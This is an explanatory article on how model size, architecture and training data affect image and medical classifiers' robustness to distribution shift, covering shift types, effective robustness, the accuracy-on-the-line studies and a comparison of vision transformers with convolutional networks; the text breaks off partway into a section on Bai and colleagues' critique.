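# How model size, architecture and training data affect an AI model's robustness to changed inputs

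## What a shift in inputs is and how robustness to it is measured

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on a collection of examples. The inputs it receives afterwards usually differ from those examples, for example because they come from another camera, another hospital or a later year. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they call a model robust if it copes well with one. Before a model goes into use, its developers choose how many parameters it has, how the computation connects them, and what data it learns from. Experiments have given conflicting results about how much each of these choices affects robustness, partly because researchers define robustness differently.

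Breast cancer screening provides a recent example of a shift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that scores mammograms for signs of cancer and recommends recalling the woman for further examination when the score passes a threshold. On archived scans from five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, the system recommended recall for 6.3% of women scanned on an older model of one manufacturer's machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model. The team then ran the system silently alongside human readers at two London services in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on the archived scans. It recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks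 the team raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, though. One standard measure of that ability is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than one without, and this was 0.98 both on the archived scans and in live use. The system was robust when measured by how it ranked cases, but not when measured by the recalls it would have caused.

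### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution, in the statistical sense, assigns a probability to every combination of an input x and a correct answer, or label, y. It splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. The link from input to label is probabilistic because two inputs that look identical can have different correct labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bases its error bounds on this probabilistic version, which allows for labelling mistakes and for causes that the input does not record.

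The usual classification names a shift after the piece that changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, sets it out as follows:

- In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian.
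- In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, recommends this assumption for diagnosis because the disease produces the symptoms and not the other way round.
- In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same. The correct answer to the same input is now different. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles both drift in this way, and Dive into Deep Learning adds the names that Americans in different regions give to soft drinks.

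Real shifts tend to combine several types. Kelly and colleagues attributed the shift in their study to new machines (a covariate shift), a change in the share of women with cancer (a label shift), and human readers who had become less likely to recall women. The live phase counted only cancers that screening found, so the readers' new habits may also have changed which scans counted as cancer, which would be a concept shift.

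The mix of shift types also varies by field. Covariate shifts dominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). In tables of economic or social data, the relation between input and label often changes because the tables leave out relevant variables. Findings about photographs may therefore not apply to data such as income records.

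### What more parameters or more old data can do

Under a covariate shift the rule that connects inputs to labels still holds, so a model that learns it better from old data can also do better on new inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this. They assumed that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true P(y|x) exactly. Ordinary training, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, is then as good as any method can be in the worst case, up to a constant factor, even though it uses old data alone. The model's excess error on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to

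Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of old examples. The matrices I_S and I_T (the Fisher information) describe how sharply the old and the new inputs pin down each parameter. Their combination is large when the new inputs depend on parameters that the old ones barely constrain. Twice the data halves the bound on the error, but a developer whose daytime images contain hardly any headlights starts from a much higher figure.

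The number of parameters matters because it affects whether the assumption holds. Suppose the true relation is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines. The line that best fits the daytime examples is then not the best line for the nighttime ones, and adding more daytime examples only estimates the same line more precisely. Ge and colleagues argue that very large models are flexible enough to meet the assumption approximately. They also show that when the assumption fails, ordinary training is no longer optimal, and giving extra weight to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs can work better.

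This is a reason to expect size to help, but the theorem applies only loosely to neural networks. It holds only above a minimum number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters, and its basic form requires the training error to have a single lowest point, which is not generally true of large networks.

Label shift needs a different remedy. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have the disease, someone with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have it, the chance is about 67%. More old records would improve the estimates of the 80% and the 10%, which haven't changed, but neither those records nor a larger model can show that the disease has become twenty times as common. Someone has to estimate the new rate from new patients and correct the model's output, much as the screening team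 moved its threshold.

When the correct answers themselves have changed, old data teaches the old answers. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out the consequences for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalizes large coefficients. Call the true coefficients β during training and β̃ afterwards. With no data, the penalty holds every coefficient at zero. With unlimited data, the model arrives at β exactly, which is now wrong. If all input features vary equally, the two errors are

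no data: κ²‖β‖²

unlimited data: (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖²

where κ is the length of the new coefficient vector relative to the old, and θ is the angle between them. Subtracting one from the other shows that old data helps only if κ cos θ is greater than ½. Suppose every effect keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its former strength. In units of ‖β‖², training cuts the error from 0.64 to 0.04, and no quantity of old examples removes the last 0.04. If the effects shrink to 40%, the untrained model has an error of 0.16 and the fully trained one 0.36.

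A larger model would not help here, since this one could already represent the true rule perfectly, but the rule it learned no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with images of handwritten digits. They shuffled some components of the test images so that these no longer matched the correct digit. When few components remained reliable, classifiers trained on more data scored worse. The classifiers were simple and the shift was artificial, but the point is general. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that the model has to be trained again, possibly with newly labelled examples.

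### Architecture, inductive bias and pre-training

The untrained ridge model predicts zero for every input because its penalty pulls it there. That is a small case of inductive bias: what an architecture and its training procedure favour before any data arrives. The architecture is the fixed plan of computation into which the parameters go, and two models with equally many parameters can have quite different ones. Inductive bias matters most where data is thin, which makes it a natural suspect when a model meets unfamiliar inputs. Four architectures recur in the experiments:

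- A multilayer perceptron passes the input through a series of layers, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next.
- A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, so that it treats a pattern alike wherever it appears.
- A transformer lets each part of the input draw on every other part, with weights that it computes from their content.
- A state-space model reads a sequence in order and carries forward a running summary of fixed size.

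Models are often trained in two rounds. Pre-training comes first and uses broad data, such as hundreds of millions of captioned photographs from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on narrower data, such as a few thousand labelled X-rays. This makes it harder to say what counts as a shift, since a model fine-tuned only on daytime scenes may have been pre-trained on many dark ones.

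### Three measures of robustness

Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples from a source that differs from the training data. It is the most important figure for someone choosing a model for new conditions. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the training source. The gap between the two is a second common measure of robustness.

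Accuracy after a shift and the gap between accuracy before and after it can rank models in opposite orders. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but its gap is 14 percentage points and the first model's is only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. But the gap is also a flawed measure, because a model that guesses at random has no gap.

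Their solution was to ask how a model does compared with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They took a set of standard models, plotted each one's accuracy under the shift against its original accuracy, and fitted a trend, β. (On many image benchmarks the points lie close to a line once both accuracies are on a logarithmic scale of odds.) The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that trend:

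ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

The measures can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shift cuts ordinary models' odds of a correct answer to a third of what they were. A model with 75% original accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1 to 1, so the trend predicts 50% accuracy after the shift. A model with 90% original accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 3 to 1, so the trend predicts 75%.

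| Invented model | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Trend predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, usual data | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 50% | 0 |
| Large, usual data | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 75% | 0 |
| Small, more varied data | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 50% | +10 points |

The large model is 25 points more accurate than the small one after the shift and has a smaller gap, but its effective robustness is zero because its accuracy on the new inputs is exactly what its original accuracy predicts. The small model with varied data has the same gap as the large one and lower accuracy after the shift, but it is the only one of the three that is more accurate on the new inputs than the trend predicts.

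In this table, larger models are more accurate under shift but have no higher ρ, so whether size makes models more robust depends on which measure is used. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in real image classifiers: changing model size, or the amount of training data from the same source, moved models along the trend rather than off it. A buyer has good reason to want a model further up the trend, but ρ is a better guide to whether a technique does anything about the shift itself. It still needs to be read alongside accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues found that, on one set of video frames, models with defences against deliberate tampering had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but those built on a common standard network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without the defence.

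Effective robustness also depends on which test counts as the original one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the website Flickr. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the original test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was. Each group scores relatively poorly on the test that matches the other group's training data, so the trend predicts a low score for it under the shift, and an ordinary score then looks like extra robustness.

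Shi and colleagues proposed predicting accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on both original tests together, which removed much of the apparent advantage. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a test set of small photographs, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models dropped from 3.9 points to 0.6. A baseline is hardest to choose when training sets vary widely. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no obvious linear trend on several shifts when the comparison included models trained on many different datasets.

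Even among models with the same training data, there is sometimes no usable trend between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on changed ones. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that detect tumours on tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training set. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A value of ρ means little in this case, and an average over the models would hide the ones that fail.

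## Hundreds of image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

Researchers found the trend behind effective robustness while checking whether image classifiers' test scores reflected a general ability to recognise objects. By 2018, developers had compared classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade. One was from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, and the other was from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Developers kept the designs that scored best, so the scores might have come to reflect how well models handled those particular images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals and running existing models on them. The team's earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had done this for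 CIFAR-10 alone and found drops in accuracy of 4 to 10 percentage points.

### Rebuilding the two test sets

The team copied the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew candidates from the larger image collection behind the original, and two graduate students labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, it searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers then saw grids of 48 candidates with the name and definition of a class, and selected the images that belonged to it. The resulting test sets were CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images, and ImageNet-V2, with 10,000.

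Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could account for only about one point. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models too closely to the old test images. Each additional point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10.1 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet-V2 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

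Recht and colleagues instead suspected that accuracy fell because of how the new images were chosen. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. When workers were asked to pick out images of a given class, they selected the average image of that class 73% of the time in the first version, 85% in the second and 93% in the third. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. ImageNet-V2 is the first version, whose selection rate is closest to the original's 71%. Changing the sampling procedure thus moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding the oldest designs. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the less frequently selected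 photographs harder. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones.

### A straight line on a stretched scale

Accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero, so a straight line between two percentages cannot hold everywhere. The line that best fits the ImageNet-V2 results in plain percentages predicts 18.8% for a model based on Fisher vectors, an older method, but the model scored 24.1%. The probit transform removes most of this problem. It replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% then counts as much as going from 50% to 84%.

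Four of the models show the effect:

| Model | Original accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Original, probit | ImageNet-V2, probit | Probit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | −0.38 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 | −0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.36 |

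The models span a decade of research and very different designs, but each one's accuracy was about a third of a probit unit lower on the new photographs.

A year later Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which included everyday objects in cluttered scenes and frames from videos. Ordinary accuracy again predicted accuracy on the new photographs, and changing the architecture improved the latter little beyond what the change in ordinary accuracy implied. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and another trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. But a large training set did not always help, since two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google had effective robustness of +1.1 and −0.2 points.

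In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested how widely the pattern held, using more than 3,000 models, including logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods, convolutional networks and transformers. They trained many models on images from one source, varying the architecture, size, training method, amount of data and random starting point. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from that source and on images from a different one. They then plotted each model as a point, with both accuracies on the probit scale, and fitted a line.

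Researchers usually report how well such a line fits as R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.990 for models tested on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the new images came from later years and each model was scored on the region of the world where it was least accurate. Other researchers found similar lines for models that answer questions about a text.

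The most important result for a developer is that model size, architecture and the amount of data from the same source affected accuracy after the shift by changing ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues varied the settings that control model size, stopped training at different points, and trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 1% to 80% of the images, making one change at a time. In each case the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A model trained on 1% of the images was much less accurate on both tests, but its accuracy on the new photographs was what its score on the old ones predicted.

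The effect of pre-training on other data depended on the dataset. Models pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate on both tests and stayed on the same line as models without pre-training. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the pre-trained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras in unfamiliar positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. Models never trained on CIFAR-10 also deviated from its line. ImageNet classifiers applied directly to CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test than the line predicted, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, was slightly above the line.

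### Larger models still make fewer mistakes on shifted images

This appears to conflict with the finding by Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, that scale affected robustness more than any other factor they studied. They pre-trained convolutional networks on up to 13 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them on several shifted collections. For a large network, increasing pre-training from 1 million to 13 million images and from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps cut the error on shifted images by a relative 20–30%. Replacing a standard network with a much wider and deeper one cut it by 5–20%.

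Errors can fall by this much while a model stays on the line. If a model's ordinary accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the ImageNet-V2 formula of Recht and colleagues, which works well in this range, predicts that its accuracy on the new images will rise from 63.1% to 68.6%. Its error rate on those images then falls from 36.9% to 31.4%, a relative reduction of 15%, but its effective robustness remains zero. Djolonga and colleagues measured errors, whereas Miller and colleagues tested whether errors fell by more than ordinary accuracy predicted.

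Djolonga and colleagues also reported that scale helped disproportionately on shifted images and only slightly on ImageNet's own test. The probit scale accounts for part of this difference. On a line with a slope of 1, a step of 0.2 units raises a model's accuracy from 85% to 89% on an easy test and from 40% to 48% on a hard one. The rest may be a real departure from the line, because the 13 million images covered many more kinds of object than the standard ImageNet training set, and Taori and colleagues found their exceptions among models trained on data of that kind. The 20–30% figure is a relative cut in error, so it can't be used to separate these two explanations. It also combines the effects of more data and longer training, and training for the full 1.12 million steps on fewer images gave worse results than stopping earlier.

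### Why a line might appear

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of the line, which they did not present as its true cause. Give every photograph a difficulty and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on the difference between them. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

probit accuracy = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

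A new test set has its own μ and σ, which are the same for every classifier, so the classifiers' accuracies on the two test sets lie on a line. This depends on the same photographs being hard for every classifier. If one classifier relies on colour and another on shape, a single number can't describe how hard an image is for both.

Miller and colleagues derived a line without any notion of difficulty. In their model, the inputs form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, one cloud for each class, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its probit accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Suppose that the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly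 parallel to any boundary chosen beforehand, so the push makes almost no difference. What remains is

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(original accuracy)

for every such classifier, however much data it learned from. A model that has seen other data may have information about the direction of the push, which would let it rise above the line.

Under this account, the line should fit poorly if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Ordinary random noise changes their shape because it adds the same variation in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 when they added such noise to CIFAR-10 images, but 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

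Neither model covers the effect of the number of parameters. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) proved a result about it in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. They analysed a simplified neural network with one layer of N units, whose random weights stay fixed, and a final layer trained on the data. In their setup, the true answer is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the covariate shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction.

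When N is greater than the number of training examples, m, the network is overparameterized, meaning that it can fit every training example without error. If training puts no penalty on large weights, the expected squared errors in their formula take the form

original inputs: E = a + b · m/(N − m)

shifted inputs: E′ = a′ + b′ · m/(N − m)

where a, b, a′ and b′ do not depend on N. With twice as many units as examples the fraction is 1, and with eleven times as many it is 0.1. Size enters both errors through the same fraction, so one can eliminate it:

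E′ = (a′ − a·b′/b) + (b′/b) · E

As the network grows, it moves down a straight line with slope b′/b. If the overall amount of variation stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift, which moves variation into directions that hardly varied in training, and at most 1 for an easy shift. When the slope is above 1, the gap between the two errors shrinks as the network grows, so larger networks in this theory are more robust by this measure, though they stay on the line.

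Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same contrast in ImageNet classifiers. The slope was above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for the photographs that workers had selected most often. Their proof, however, concerns squared errors rather than probit accuracies, and the relation is far from straight when the network has fewer units than training examples. The constants also depend on the number of training examples, so the theory explains why models of different sizes fall on the same line, but not why models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 do too.

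### Shifts that break the line

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' 2021 study is a set of tissue slides from a new hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Models that were equally accurate on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from chance to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and neither did pre-training on ImageNet. Randomly altering the training images heavily narrowed it considerably but did not remove it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so a test with many patches contains far fewer independent cases than it seems to.

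How common such exceptions are depends on which shifts one examines. In 2022 Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures for *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. Accuracy on the shifted data rose in a clear line with ordinary accuracy in only some of the pairs. In others, models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy differed widely after the shift, every model failed on the shifted images, or the two accuracies had no visible relation. Where nearly equal models differed widely, their order was largely random from one shift to another. This counts against the explanation that the original tests were too easy to separate good models from bad, because the same models should then have come out ahead on every shift.

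This is a serious objection to treating the line as a general law. It weakens the practical advice less, because Wenzel and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy was still the best single predictor of accuracy after a shift. They also found no pair of datasets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did systematically worse on the new data, but Teney and colleagues reported such cases the same year in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022).

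Wrong labels in the training data can produce a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of building or site was correlated with the region of the world. The region was a spurious feature, meaning that it was correlated with the right answer in the training data but did not determine it. With correct labels, networks that fitted all their training data still showed a rising trend. When the team corrupted labels with a probability of one half and the networks fitted those too, networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on the new images. Networks that did not fit every wrong label, because they had narrower layers or stopped training early, showed a rising but weaker trend.

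This happens because a wrong label has no basis in the relevant parts of an image, so a network can fit it only by giving weight to irrelevant details. Relying on these details does little harm until a shift changes them all at once. In a simulation with a linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding examples with some wrong labels raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grew with the dataset. Corrupting half the labels is extreme, but this mechanism is one way a large model's capacity could become a disadvantage.

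### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed the average trend but also found exceptions. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tested ImageNet classifiers on images gradually altered to resemble, for instance, a cartoon or a painting, found that larger models were more robust and attributed part of the effect to their higher ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy predicted robustness less well across different architectures. One transformer, for example, was more robust than a convolutional network with higher ordinary accuracy.

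The more fundamental criticism concerns the choice of tests. Salaudeen and three co-authors argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, also from 2025, that many popular benchmarks show a rising line because they contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model relying on spurious features. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) had already provided some evidence for this by showing that the line bent into a crescent when the data contained a spurious feature.

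In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in existing tests. They recorded which shifted images each of up to 4,200 models classified correctly. An algorithm then selected images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, and the team checked the result on models the algorithm had not used.

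The chest X-ray test, in which models sorted images into normal and abnormal, had the largest share of shifted images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. Across all 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86, but on 55,000 of them (77%) it was −0.60. The overall correlation was positive because accuracy on the remaining X-rays rose steeply enough to outweigh this decline. The relation was also inverse on 60,000 of 146,722 tissue images from one hospital (about 41%), but on only about 6% of the shifted images in a collection of drawings and photographs.

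An algorithm that searches for the worst subset will find a worse one than a user would meet by chance. Still, the correlation stayed strongly positive in randomly chosen subsets and was close to zero for the images that most models got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the result. It is harder to say which patients are affected, because the X-rays in the selected set differed only modestly from the rest on the features that the team reported. For example, one category of disease of the lung's lining appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% overall.

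A line that holds for average accuracy may not hold for accuracy on the worst-off group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined a shift in which the link between a record's source and its label changes, and found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy before and after the shift. However, it compared only five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, which is too few to establish much. Salaudeen and colleagues provide far more evidence, but it comes from hospital scans, wildlife cameras, online comments and similar collections. They did not test ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, where the line fits best.

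## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, changing a classifier's architecture usually moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy rather than off it, but most image classifiers of that period were convolutional networks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Within a year, other researchers reported that these vision transformers were much more robust to changed images than convolutional networks. It was hard to tell whether the architecture was the reason, because the transformers often also had more parameters and newer training methods.

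### How a convolution processes an image

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer contains a set of small filters, typically 3 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, so each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The layer places a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies every weight by the number underneath it, and adds up the results:

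y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b, c) · x(i + a, j + b, c)

Here i and j give the position in the image, a and b run over the filter, and c runs over the three colours. The layer moves the filter across the image and repeats the calculation with the same weights. If the weights are negative on the left and positive on the right, y is large wherever a dark area borders a lighter one to its right. The output is a map of where these edges occur, and the next layer applies its own filters to the maps from the first.

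This procedure builds in two assumptions about images. The first is locality, meaning that pixels that belong together are near each other, so a filter only needs to cover a small area. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that if an object moves ten pixels to the right, the layer's response moves by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged, apart from effects at the image's edges. A filter that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere.

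Convolutional filters are local, so each one has a narrow field of view. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters cover an area 5 pixels wide, and ten layers cover 21. Networks widen their view faster by shrinking the feature maps between layers. A ResNet, the standard convolutional network in most of these comparisons, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a map 56 positions wide in its first two steps. Even so, only the later layers combine information from opposite corners of the image.

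### How self-attention processes an image

A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of pieces. In one common version, with 86 million parameters, it works as follows:

1. It cuts the image, 224 pixels on each side, into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector (a list of numbers) for the patch, and adds another learned vector for the patch's position.
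3. From each patch's vector it computes three more vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v.
4. It scores every pair of patches by how well the query of one matches the key of the other.
5. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take an average of all the values.

The last two steps are the self-attention:

A(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

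output_i = Σ_j A(i, j) v_j

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. With only three patches and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer does this twelve times in parallel with different matrices (each copy is called a head), and then passes every patch separately through a small multilayer perceptron. After twelve such layers, the network reads the class from an extra vector that has gone through the same steps as the patches.

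A vision transformer builds in far fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network does. It turns every patch into a vector in the same way, but it can combine information from any patches, however far apart, from the first layer onwards. At the start of training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the transformer learned from data part of what a convolutional network assumes. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the early layers used mainly nearby patches, while others used most of the image.

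A vision transformer has to learn from examples that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Suppose the cars in a small collection of photographs all happen to be in the lower left corner. A transformer can learn that a wheel in that corner means a car, and this rule fits the training images as well as the correct one. It needs photographs of cars in other places to rule this out. A convolutional network has much more difficulty expressing such a rule because it applies the same filters everywhere. With enough photographs, however, the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image directly may become an advantage.

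### How many images a transformer needs

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this in two experiments. In the first, they pre-trained transformers of different sizes on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (a larger version with about 21,000 classes) and JFT-300M (a private Google collection). They then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet and recorded their ordinary accuracy there.

| Pre-training collection | 86 million parameters | 307 million | 632 million |
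|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 77.9% | 76.5% | not tested |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When pre-trained on the smallest collection, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and large ResNets beat both. Going from 14 million to 303 million images barely helped the smallest transformer but added about two points for the middle one and three for the largest. How much data a transformer can use therefore depends on its size. With some additional fine-tuning techniques, the largest transformer reached 88.6%, against 87.5% for the best ResNet pre-trained on the same images. The transformer's pre-training took about a quarter of the computing time.

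The second experiment used random subsets of JFT-300M to vary the number of images but not the kind. The team kept each network unchanged after pre-training and fitted only a linear classifier to its outputs, using a few labelled images per class. With 9 million pre-training images, a transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that needed about as much computation, but it did better with 90 million or more. A larger pair showed the same reversal.

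In hybrids, which put a transformer on top of a ResNet, built-in assumptions about images likewise helped the small models but made no difference to the largest. A small hybrid reached 84.9% on ImageNet with less than half the computation of a pure transformer that reached 84.2%. At the largest size compared, the hybrid and the pure transformer both scored 87.1%.

The crossing point also depends on how the networks are trained. The subset experiment used the same settings for every amount of data, with no extra measures against overfitting on the small subsets. In *How to train your ViT?* (2021), Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues tested 28 combinations of two kinds of such measures, data augmentation and regularization. Data augmentation alters the training images, for example by distorting them randomly or by blending two images and their labels. Regularization constrains the network itself,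 for example by switching off random parts of it during training.

With the best combination of data augmentation and regularization, transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were about as accurate as the same transformers trained without either on ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger. With these measures and longer training, transformers trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat earlier ones trained on JFT-300M. Augmentation can teach a network some of what is built into a convolution. For example, a network trained on images of the same dog in several positions learns that position doesn't matter.

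Matching the accuracy of a model trained on more data still took about the same amount of computation, because the network had to go through the smaller collection many more times. When Steiner and colleagues kept computation fixed, almost every form of augmentation or regularization hurt models trained on ImageNet-21k, except the largest ones.

Augmented images were also a poorer substitute for new ones when the task changed. The team tested models trained with the same amount of compute on 19 other tasks, including classifying satellite images and judging distances. Those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were clearly better in all three categories of task, although the difference on ImageNet was much less clear. This matters more for robustness than the factor of ten, because a distorted photograph of a dog adds no information about objects missing from the collection.

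### Matching size, data and training

These experiments mostly measured accuracy on familiar kinds of images. Studies of changed images often compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that has about 86 million. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that this confused the effect of architecture with that of size, and that the two networks often also differed in training data, training length and augmentation.

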